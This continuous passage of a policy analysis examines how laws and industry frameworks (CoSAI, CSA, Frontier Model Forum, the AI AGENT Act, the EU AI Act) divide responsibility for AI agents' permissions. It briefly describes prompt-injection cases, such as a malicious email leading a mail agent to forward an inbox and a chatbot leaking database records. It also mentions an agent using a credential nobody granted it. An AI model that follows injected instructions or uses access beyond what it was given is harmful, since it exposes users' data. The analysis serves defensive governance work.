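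Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. For permissions, embedding evaluators may be the most useful of the five, because someone inside the company could see which systems its agents can reach without waiting for a quarterly summary. The outline also includes government power to block risky training, which no state law provides.

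The speed limit in Amodei's outline comes closest to restricting what an agent may do. The law would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This would restrict the developer's own agents but not a customer's, and Amodei does not present it as a rule about credentials.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would go much further. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with one or two of these can be very useful and still fairly easy to control. For example, a program that predicts protein structures is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre wants to prevent companies from building systems that are strong in all three, mainly by capping the computing power used to train and run them.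 Companies that come close would face strict liability.

Unlike the state laws, this proposal makes autonomy part of the test. That makes it more relevant to permissions, but it also makes it harder to decide which models are covered, because autonomy depends partly on training and partly on the harness. A developer could release a general, intelligent model that waits for instructions, and an operator could put it in a loop with a budget, a browser and no approval step. A rule on models would have to account for what operators might add, or treat anyone who adds it as a developer. The cap on computing power avoids this problem by restricting the most powerful models regardless of how they are used, but it also blocks harmless uses.

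### Why regulate the developer

A good part of the case for regulating model developers is that there are few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that this is few enough for government staff to assess them directly, possibly faster and more independently than private assessors would. The same approach would be impractical for operators, who are too numerous even if inspectors looked only at customer service agents.

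Having few companies to supervise helps only if the supervising agency has the staff and powers to do it, because even a few companies can overwhelm a small agency. Under one framework, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

Developers also have the most expertise. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet argues that model developers bear "a particular responsibility" because of their resources and technical knowledge. The report treats an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding added, so a developer has to consider the agents others build on its model as well as its own. To identify risks, the developer would map the broad ways harm could occur,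 while downstream companies would work out specific scenarios and, in the end, do little more than fill in a form.

This division of labour is sensible for a danger such as deception, which a restaurant with a booking agent has no means of studying. It is less convincing for permissions, because if the form asked which records the agent can delete, only the restaurant or its software supplier could answer. The Future Society's report gives duties to developers, system builders and deploying organisations, so "particular" here means a larger share of the duties, not all of them.

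A better argument is that when a developer improves a hosted model, every customer who uses the new version gets the improvement without doing anything. Anthropic describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. As a sign of the training's effect, the company reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. This is Anthropic's own measurement and does not show that Claude pauses at the right moments. But no operator could have produced the same change across thousands of other companies' agents. The benefit does not reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

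A harmful tendency in a popular model appears in every agent built on it, however skilled the operator. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. An operator that rents the model can do none of these things. It can write firmer instructions and restrict the agent more tightly, but neither removes the tendency from the model.

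Some jobs, like answering mail, require a dangerous permission, so an operator that follows all the security advice may still have to rely on the model's judgement. Better training might also have helped at PocketOS, if it had made the model stop and ask before using a credential nobody had given it. The same training would have protected other companies that leave tokens in their files.

Operators who want a safer model also have trouble choosing one. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agent systems resist injected instructions. Companies test their own systems by their own methods, without independent verification. An operator needs that comparison to decide whether an agent can safely read outside mail and send replies. A law could require developers to run common tests and publish the results. This would help operators set permissions without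 requiring developers to know anything about a particular customer.

### What a rule on models misses

One objection is that a developer cannot foresee every combination of tools. A 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine illustrates the difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system then ran at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

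The developer had a second attempt, its own staff and a simple task, and its results still did not carry over to another office. The sums were trivial, and two trials do not prove much, but a typical customer's agent is harder to predict because the developer has never seen the customer's systems. That agent may have access to both a folder of contracts and a tool that posts to a public website. Each is harmless alone, but an agent with both could publish the contracts.

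Supporters of regulating developers can answer that a developer does not need to foresee every configuration. It knows that customers will connect its model to mail, browsers, databases and command lines, and it can test how the model behaves with each. It can also test what the model does when it finds a password or someone tries to trick it. The EU code's standard of reasonable foresight seems about right, because it would excuse a developer for missing one customer's unusual configuration but not for failing to test a coding model with a command line.

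This answer works for the model's behaviour but much less well for access. A developer can test how often a model deletes the wrong record, but testing cannot establish which records a given agent should be able to delete. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules for individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people put agents to use. They also find that agents worsen existing information gaps between model developers, system builders and deploying organisations, and that requiring developers to disclose more does not solve the problem of scattered responsibility. Two of the three work at The Future Society, so this doubt comes from people close to the argument for developers' special responsibility.

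A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that the frontier laws can miss dangerous permissions. A hospital might run an agent on a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations and let it edit every patient's record when it only needs to book appointments. Even if the model had no hidden aims or unusual capabilities, one malicious message could lead the agent to alter thousands of records. The frontier laws would not apply to the model, its developer or the hospital.

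Lowering the threshold would bring more developers under the rules and impose much of the cost that legislators hoped to spare smaller companies. It still wouldn't change the hospital's credential. Even a flawless assessment of the model would miss the fault, which is in the hospital's database settings.

All three state frontier laws provide that their duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone else of responsibility. A developer can therefore have a duty to the public to test its model carefully, while the hospital has a duty to its patients to limit its agent to booking appointments. The frontier laws specify the developer's duty in some detail and leave the hospital's to whatever other law applies to it.

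## The case for dividing the duty among suppliers

A hospital that lets its booking agent edit every patient's record may have bought the agent from a software company, which built it on a third company's agent platform. The frontier laws give duties to neither supplier. People who want to divide the duty argue that each company should answer for the part it controls. Suppose the software company requested too much access, the platform ran every tool call unchecked, and the model followed instructions in a malicious message. The software company, the platform company and the model developer could each have prevented or reduced the harm. They would have little reason to change if a regulator penalised only the hospital.

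Dividing the duty works only if each company knows which part is its own. Cloud companies and their customers have divided responsibility for security for more than fifteen years, and the main proposals for agents start from that model.

### The cloud precedent

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties between AWS and the customers that rent its servers. AWS is responsible for everything from the physical security of its data centres up to the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer is responsible for the operating system on its rented machine, the applications it installs and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies. AWS's *Shared responsibility* explains the common shorthand, in which AWS handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service, so a customer that rents a ready-made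 database is responsible for less than one that rents a bare machine.

The firewall is the closest parallel to an agent's permissions. The customer decides what the firewall should block, and AWS has to make sure that the firewall blocks it. If the customer opens its database to the whole internet, the firewall has worked correctly and the customer answers for the result. If the same division applied to agents, the platform provider would answer for whether a permission rule works, and the operator for which rule it chose.

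The US National Security Agency's experience suggests this division helps but also causes mistakes. NSA's *Top Ten Cloud Security Mitigation Strategies* attributes many cloud breaches to customers' errors in configuring their own part. Virtualization Review (2020) quotes earlier NSA guidance that such errors often arise from misunderstanding shared responsibility. Customers presumably thought the provider was handling something it had left to them. They also have to take the provider's part largely on trust. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) notes that customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure and should consider outside assessments. An operator that rents a model or an agent platform has the same problem.

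The analogy to cloud computing is imperfect because a rented server doesn't search for databases that its customer left unsecured, while an agent may find a stray credential and use it, or an attacker may manipulate it into doing so. In cloud computing, an investigator can often tell whether the provider's part or the customer's part failed. With an agent, an excessive permission and a mistake by the model often both contribute to an incident. This makes blame harder to assign, but it also gives two companies a way to prevent the same incident, which is a fairly good reason to give both of them duties.

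### Five layers and one accountable party

The most detailed attempt to extend the cloud model is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The Coalition is an industry group that works through OASIS, a standards body, and its governing board approved the framework on May 26, 2026. It has five layers:

- **Business and usage** covers an organisation's policies, legal compliance and training of staff.
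- **Information** covers data, including which data an agent can reach.
- **Application** covers the agent itself, its tools and its connections to other systems.
- **Platform** covers the services that host models and run agents.
- **Model provider** covers how a company trains, tests and documents a model.

Anthropic's four layers are the parts of one agent, whereas these are areas of work that different companies might own. The Coalition also defines eight roles. Six are the suppliers of models, model serving, computing platforms, agent platforms, applications and data. The other two are users and the people who govern AI inside an organisation.

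The framework's central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". Its tables use terms from a common project-management convention, in which the accountable party answers for the result and the responsible party does the work. Several companies can therefore work on the same activity, but only one has to answer for it if it fails.

The Coalition illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its safeguards and extract personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating its customers from each other, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application builder is accountable for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying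 organisation is accountable for classifying the data and defining what the chatbot could access. After an incident, the Coalition wants people to ask which layer's controls failed and who has to fix them, rather than whose fault it was.

Four rows of the Coalition's tables matter most for permissions:

| Activity | Who is accountable | Who is responsible | Who supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins and data connections | Application builder | Deploying organisation or user | Model developer, cloud provider, agent platform provider |
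| Application safety systems | Application builder | Deploying organisation or user | Model developer, cloud provider, agent platform provider |
| Integration security | Application builder | Deploying organisation or user | Cloud provider, agent platform provider |
| Identity and access management | Deploying organisation or user | Cloud provider | Agent platform provider, application builder |

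The first three rows assign responsibility for what an agent connects to to the application builder, who would also carry out most of OWASP's mitigations. The identity row assigns responsibility to the deploying organisation, with the cloud provider doing the work. That makes sense for staff accounts, because a company knows who works there and who has left, but less so for an agent's token, since the builder usually decides which access to request.

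According to notes elsewhere in the framework, application builders design the boundaries on an agent's tools, and agent platform providers implement a permission framework. Organisations set the business rules and monitor how agents use their tools. Builders should also limit an agent's memory and retrieval to the minimum data its task needs, essentially least privilege for reading. The framework has no equivalent row for the actions an agent's credential allows.

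### How autonomy shifts accountability

The Coalition ranks agents from L0 to L5 by how much they do without a person, adapting a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At L0 the system only supplies information, as a search engine does. At L1 a person starts each small step, as with code completion. The user or the user's organisation is accountable for everything the agent does at these two levels, because a person started or approved each operation.

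At L2 and L3, the application builder becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour. An L2 agent carries out a plan after someone approves it, so the builder has to make the approval step work. An L3 agent acts within guardrails while a person monitors it, so the builder has to make sure the guardrails work. The agent platform provider supplies reliable monitoring and enforcement for the builder to configure.

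An L4 agent works alone within one area, and a person handles only exceptions. An L5 agent makes decisions across several areas, and a person reviews them afterwards. At both levels, the agent platform provider shares accountability with the builder, while the deploying organisation still defines the agent's boundaries and the rules for intervening. For L5 agents, the Coalition advises the deploying organisation to get contractual commitments from the platform provider about the outcomes of the agent's decisions.

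A person who reads an agent's log the next morning can't catch mistakes in time, as someone who approves every step can, so more of the duty should fall on whoever built the automatic controls. The amount of evidence required also rises with an agent's autonomy. Operators of L4 and L5 agents should regularly review each agent's permissions and test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment.

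But the scale measures supervision, not access. The Coalition's example of an L4 agent produces scheduled reports and might need only to read a sales table. An L1 agent with an administrator's password could delete the whole database after one careless click. Under the framework, the platform provider shares accountability for the reporting agent but not for the one that could delete the database.

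The Coalition also leaves the model developer out of this shift. More autonomy means more decisions that nobody checks, so the model's judgement matters more. The developer remains accountable for the model's own safety at every level, but the Coalition needs to explain why the platform's share of accountability grows with autonomy and the developer's doesn't.

The deploying organisation rates its own agents, and the rating affects who answers for them. A high rating moves accountability to the suppliers, so a customer would benefit from one, while a supplier would prefer a low rating. The Coalition doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements over ratings, other than asking organisations to review those of more autonomous agents every quarter.

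### Where the framework breaks its own rule

The clearest inconsistency concerns the software that carries out tool calls. In its descriptions of the roles, the Coalition gives agent platform providers "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution and gives application builders "supporting responsibility" for them. In the tables, the builder is accountable for application safety, and the platform provider only supports it. If an agent's harness runs a tool call that it should have blocked, either company could cite the framework to argue that the other is responsible.

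One way to reconcile the two is to divide the activity into smaller parts. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026), a consultant's guide for companies that use Claude, does this with hosting. When one company runs the application and another runs the model, the guide treats the application's uptime and the model's availability as separate activities, each with its own accountable party. The same method would work for tool calls. The builder would answer for writing a rule that denies a call, and the platform provider would answer for enforcing it. AWS and its customers divide responsibility for the firewall this way, but the Coalition hasn't written its framework that way.

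Finer division doesn't help as much with L4 and L5, where the Coalition describes accountability for the agent's behaviour as shared. The model, harness, tools and instructions produce that behaviour together, so responsibility for it is hard to divide. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), a summary of the framework, gives the example of an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the builder for guardrails on what it may agree to, and the customer's organisation for the business rules and for when a person gets involved. This is clearer than "shared accountability", and it suggests that the Coalition would do better to replace the phrase with a list of each party's responsibilities. The summary doesn't say who answers if the agent accepts unauthorised terms, only that the parties should settle this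 before deployment.

The framework's evidence requirements have a similar problem, because they list two accountable parties for three of the five layers. The application builder and the agent platform provider are both listed for the application layer, where most decisions about permissions belong. This would be consistent with the rule if each party is accountable for only part of the layer, but an organisation would still have to work out which one to call after an incident.

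These are faults in a first version, and later versions could correct them without abandoning the idea. But they show that a rule of one accountable party is harder to apply to agents than to announce. The boundary between the builder and the agent platform is the least settled, and much of the practical control over tool calls lies there.

### Two other ways to divide it

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on June 22, 2026. The model starts from an existing catalogue of 247 control objectives, with responsibility for each assigned among five supply-chain roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The Alliance designed the catalogue for AI services in general and found that agents complicate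 this division because they hand work to other agents, remember things between sessions and use tools across company boundaries. The new model maps the assignments onto a ten-layer description of an agent and identifies the gaps.

Its main addition is an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. The Coalition looks for one accountable party for each activity, and the Alliance also wants one for the whole agent. This gives an injured customer or a regulator a party to approach first, and it prevents a company from escaping accountability by passing the work to another company's agent.

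The drawback is that an owner may have to answer for failures it couldn't have prevented. If the owner is the business using the agent, as the name suggests, this approach is close to regulating operators, with a list of duties for suppliers added. The hospital would answer to its patients for an altered record and then make a claim against the software company. That could work well for a hospital with lawyers, but it would be harder for a sole trader whose only contract is the supplier's standard terms.

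The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, divides the work more loosely in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 3, 2026). The brief splits it among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties and users. It makes developers responsible for the underlying models and for continuing work against prompt injection, and deployers responsible for least privilege, sandboxing and monitoring. Third parties, such as merchants whose sites an agent visits, "may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority".

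The brief defines providers of tools and harnesses but assigns them no duty. This omission matters because the brief later describes the harness as a natural place to monitor, check and log an agent's actions. The brief also uses "developers" first for those who build an agent or its underlying system and then for those responsible for the model, so it isn't clear where a separate application builder belongs. Much of it describes only what developers and deployers "can" do, so a deployer that does none of it has broken no commitment.

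The Forum's brief is more useful on which permissions are dangerous together. Some practitioners call access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally a "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker who sends it the right message. The brief illustrates this with an email agent much like OWASP's. An operator could remove or weaken one part of the combination by limiting the agent to mail from trusted senders, narrowing its access to the inbox, or letting it write only to approved recipients.

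The brief leaves deployers to weigh such limits against the agent's usefulness. A more flexible alternative, which the brief treats as an open research question, is to give an agent a permission only when a task requires it and remove it immediately afterwards. This suits a one-off job better than a recurring one, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. It would also require cooperation from companies that issue credentials, and the brief does not assign that responsibility to any particular company.

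### Who drew the lines

The Coalition's framework has three equal authors, Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson, and someone from Cisco co-led the group that produced it. Contributors and reviewers came from companies including Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell, and the chairs of the technical committee are from Anthropic and IBM. The framework carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of every member. The Alliance released its model without listing individual authors. The Forum's brief is also unsigned and draws on discussions with the Forum's security experts and others in the field.

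Most of the companies named in the Coalition's framework sell models, platforms, hardware or security products. They don't have to perform or pay for any duty that falls on a customer. The Forum, an association of model developers, makes deployers responsible for least privilege in its brief. Security practitioners do the same, so the developers' financial interest doesn't make the advice wrong.

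Suppliers also know more than anyone else about which controls exist and who can operate them, so a division drawn up without them would probably be worse. The Coalition made some choices that its members might not have liked, such as holding model developers accountable for susceptibility to prompt injection, a weakness that nobody has fully fixed. Many of these companies also have several roles, so a duty that Google avoids as a model developer may fall to it as a cloud provider.

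A bigger concern, which the Coalition acknowledges, is that its framework defines who is accountable but sets no consequences for a supplier that doesn't do its part. The Coalition leaves those to regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, which divides responsibility in its own way, and to contracts, where a customer might negotiate an indemnity. In its playbook, the Coalition tells organisations to update their suppliers' contracts and to set up a committee with an executive sponsor and a leader for each of the five layers, but a shop with four employees could not fill that committee.

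The framework gives customers a list of documents to ask for, which helps because they can't inspect what they rent. For example, a model developer should supply the results of its own testers' attacks, and an agent platform provider should document its agents' behaviour and how to override them. A small customer could at least choose a supplier that publishes these documents. But the customer can't learn from either document whether a particular credential is too broad.

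### The mail assistant under the Coalition's tables

The mail assistant is a good test of whether dividing the duty leaves anything out. It should only read and summarise messages, but it can also send them. The Coalition lists email assistants among the uses of finished AI software. For each decision that could have stopped the assistant from forwarding an inbox, the table below gives the nearest entry in the framework.

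| Decision | Nearest entry | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a connector that can send as well as read | Plugins and data connections | Application builder |
| Training the model to resist hidden instructions | Model safety and security | Model developer |
| Blocking a proposed call to the send function | Tool execution, or application safety | Agent platform provider has "primary responsibility" under the first; application builder is accountable under the second |
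| Choosing the scopes in the access token | Identity and access management, or integration security | Deploying organisation under the first; application builder under the second |
| Publishing a read-only version of the connector | No specific entry | Unassigned |
| Offering a scope for drafting mail without sending it | No specific entry | Unassigned |
| Checking whether the user authorised a request to send | No specific entry | Unassigned |
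| Cancelling the token after an attack | No specific entry | Unassigned |

The first two rows work well because the builder picked the connector and only the model developer can retrain the model. The dispute over blocking a call matters when the builder uses a managed platform, since the platform provider's software might run the call. If the builder wrote its own harness, it has both roles and there is no dispute.

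The token's row is the most important, because a read-only token would have been enough to stop the attack. Choosing the token's scopes is clearly part of both access management, for which the deploying organisation is accountable and the builder only gives support, and connecting the assistant securely to a mail service, for which the builder is accountable. The builder should probably answer for the choice, because it writes the request. Adding a row for the scope of credentials would settle who is accountable.

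The next three rows fall outside the framework mainly because it was designed around the companies that supply an AI system. Gmail does not supply the assistant in this example, although the assistant is useless without it. Gmail's nearest role is data provider, whose duties concern the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data. None of those duties requires a mail service to offer narrower permissions or to check what a user authorised. The author of a stand-alone connector has no clear role either, unless that author also provides an agent platform.

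Cancelling the token is easy to overlook. The Coalition requires builders to provide a way for people to stop an autonomous agent immediately, but stopping the agent does not cancel its token. If the attacker has copied the token, it will keep working until it expires or someone revokes it at the mail service. The framework puts the deploying organisation in charge of incident procedures, so that organisation might be expected to revoke the token, but it may not know which tokens the builder holds.

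The autonomy scale gives odd results here as well. A summariser that runs whenever the user presses a button looks like L1, where the user is accountable for every action because they initiated it. But the user asked for a summary and did not initiate the forwarding. If the same assistant runs every morning on a schedule, it looks more like the Coalition's example of L4, and the builder and the platform provider become accountable, even though the token, the connector and the attack are the same.

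### A bill built on delegation

A bill in the US Senate would narrow some of these gaps. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and it is pending before the Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill mainly aims to promote competition. His office's *AI AGENT Act* summary describes a market in which users can freely switch agents and startups can compete with the largest technology companies. To make that safe, the bill would regulate how a user delegates authority to an agent.

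The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has expressly authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A company offering such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent could use the interfaces that large online platforms must provide. A platform would count as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, a threshold Gmail would almost certainly meet.

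Under the draft, an agent could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and it would have to keep real-time records of its actions. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties. No contract or consent form could waive these duties. The draft places them on the agent, but it requires the company behind the agent to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. That company would also answer for a pattern of violations and could lose its registration.

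Under the draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also have to identify or develop standards for delegation, covering credentials with limited scope, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation and auditable records. The Coalition's tables leave out this technical detail. In the mail assistant example, the user could cancel the delegation, and the cancellation would have to reach Gmail promptly. Gmail could also refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered. Forwarding the inbox would violate the user's directions, and the builder would have to show that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

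It is less certain how narrow the credential would be. The draft would not require the assistant's builder to request only the access its task needs, and it would not expressly require Gmail to separate drafting from sending. A standard for limited credentials could lead to that separation, or it could allow the scopes that platforms already offer. The draft would let the Commission set the authorised scope for agents in particular commercial settings, which is closer to a permission rule than anything in the three state frontier laws, but the Commission might never use that power.

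Promoting competition can also work against security. Large platforms would have to give agents broad access, letting them manage a user's interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform could set reasonable security standards, but if it denied an agent access under them, it would have to report the denial to the Commission, explain it to the agent's provider and allow time for a fix. The provider could then appeal. These rules would stop a platform from using security as an excuse to exclude a rival, but they would also make it more burdensome to refuse access out of caution. Some platforms may therefore admit agents they have doubts about.

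The draft partly addresses the concern about suppliers assessing themselves. Providers might be able to register by attesting to their own compliance, but the Commission or an approved certification body would then evaluate the registration. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, though it could still get all of it from the industry as a whole.

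Training a model would not by itself bring a developer under the draft, but a developer that offered or operated a covered agent would have the same duties as any other provider. A developer whose consumer AI service passed the 50-million threshold would also have a large platform's duties, because the draft counts AI services among the online services it covers. Warner presented the bill with a second one, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment. Together, the bills would divide the duty roughly as this case recommends, with one law covering the model and the other covering the authority that people give an agent.

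The division would still be incomplete. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate losses when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, whether through its own error or because someone manipulated it. The bill also focuses on agents that consumers use on large platforms, so the hospital's booking agent, which works in the hospital's own records with a credential the hospital issued, would not have to register with anyone.

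## How the EU AI Act divides duties for agents

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, gives separate duties to the company that trains a model, the company that sells a product built on it and the organisation that uses the product. For agents, though, most of these duties depend on what the agent is for rather than what it can access.

### Three roles in one agent

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains how the Act got this structure. Legislators first wrote it around AI systems, meaning products for particular uses, and made each system's provider the main accountable party. When large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT emerged during the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for the models on which such systems are built.

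The provider of a general-purpose model is the model developer. The provider of an AI system is whoever puts the system on the market, or into use, under its own name, usually the application builder. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, usually the deploying organisation.

One agent can involve a model provider, a system provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it is also an AI system because it usually has an interface. If a law firm uses an agent that a software company built on Claude, Anthropic is the model provider, the software company is the system provider and the law firm is the deployer. If Anthropic sells the firm its own agent, Anthropic is both the model provider and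 the system provider.

Some rules apply to agents regardless of their purpose. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and since August 2, 2026 it has required transparency from agents that talk to people or generate content. These rules don't limit which files an agent can open. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Designation brings the risk-management duties set out in the code of practice, which don't limit a customer's choice of tools either. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

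### Purpose decides who has duties

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. An agent can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. The hospital's booking agent probably fits neither description, even if it can edit many patients' records.

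The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks continuously and make it accurate, robust and secure. The provider also has to put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. The Act asks for these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise when they interact with other systems. Although none of these requirements is specifically about permissions, a provider that gave a high-risk agent needless access would have trouble showing that it had managed the risk.

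The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition is hard to apply to an agent sold for any kind of office work. In 2025, CEE Legal Matters quoted Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, who thought a provider could argue that it had not designed its system for a high-risk purpose, which is different from failing to prevent high-risk use.

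The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, are stricter. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude them if the provider's examples or advertising promote the same uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore couldn't easily avoid the high-risk classification by splitting recruitment into harmless-looking steps.

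These guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on July 23, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

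If the draft is adopted in its current form, a company that sells a general office agent will have to either accept the duties of a provider of high-risk systems or rule out high-risk uses throughout its materials and give up some customers, such as recruitment departments.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer can take over the provider's role without writing any software. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the Act's text as amended up to July 2026, this happens to any third party that does one of the following:

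- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose is the most relevant to general-purpose agents. When any of these happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help its successor comply. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. For example, if a new provider learned that an agent sometimes deletes files when asked to tidy a folder, it could deny the agent permission to delete.

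However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion fits badly with the draft guidelines, under which a company that sells a general office agent must clearly rule out high-risk uses to avoid being a high-risk provider. The same wording will often release the company from helping a customer that ignores the restriction. If the company doesn't rule out those uses, its agent is probably high-risk from the start and the company remains the provider. The duty to help would therefore matter mainly for rebranded or modified high-risk systems, and for systems with a narrower purpose whose providers never mentioned high-risk uses.

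A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that a supplier should not have to do the paperwork for customers who use its agent for hiring after being told not to. But the customer then becomes responsible for a system it may not be able to inspect, and the disclaimer does not make job applicants any safer.

Article 25 also covers companies further up the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The requirement applies to the author of a commercial mail connector, who had no clear role in the Coalition's framework, but only when the agent using the connector is high-risk. It is unclear whether a customer that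 has become the provider could use this requirement to get the help that the supplier's disclaimer ruled out.

### What deployers must do, and when

Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems a lighter set of duties. According to Meyers and colleagues, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and share relevant performance data. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must tell people when it makes or supports decisions about them.

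Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which could restrict an agent to the access it needs, though the article itself doesn't require that restriction. If the instructions limit an agent to read-only access, a deployer that lets it delete files is breaking the Act. The provider would have to write the limit in general terms because it has never seen the deployer's systems.

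None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. An employer that ranks applicants with an agent in early 2027 will have no duties under Article 26, although data protection and discrimination law will still apply. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

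### An office agent that ranks applicants

Suppose a software company sells a general office agent built on another company's model. An employer connects it to a shared drive and has it draft letters and find documents. Then a manager gives it the files of 200 job applicants and tells it to rank them.

Ranking applicants is almost certainly a high-risk use. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, reports that the draft guidelines list tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says that even when a person makes the final decision, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances.

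Who has the provider's duties depends largely on what the software company wrote about its agent before the manager ever opened it.

| What the software company's materials say | Software company's role | Employer's role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suits any office task, including hiring | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| Nobody may use the agent for hiring or other high-risk purposes, stated consistently | No longer the provider of this system, and owes no help | Provider and deployer, if it has changed the purpose |
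| The agent is for a narrower purpose, such as drafting letters, with nothing said about high-risk uses | No longer the provider of this system, but owes documentation, known failures and technical access | Provider and deployer, if it has changed the purpose |

In every row, the model developer keeps its general duties for the model, and it may have to agree with the provider of the high-risk system on what information to supply.

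The condition in the last column is the hardest part. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), another CERRE paper, discusses a very similar case. A company that uses a general-purpose system to build a recruiting tool that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This is because the company has given the system a new purpose, even though it has changed nothing technical in it. But if HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, and still do the ranking by hand, Schnurr thinks it is much less clear that the employer has become a provider.

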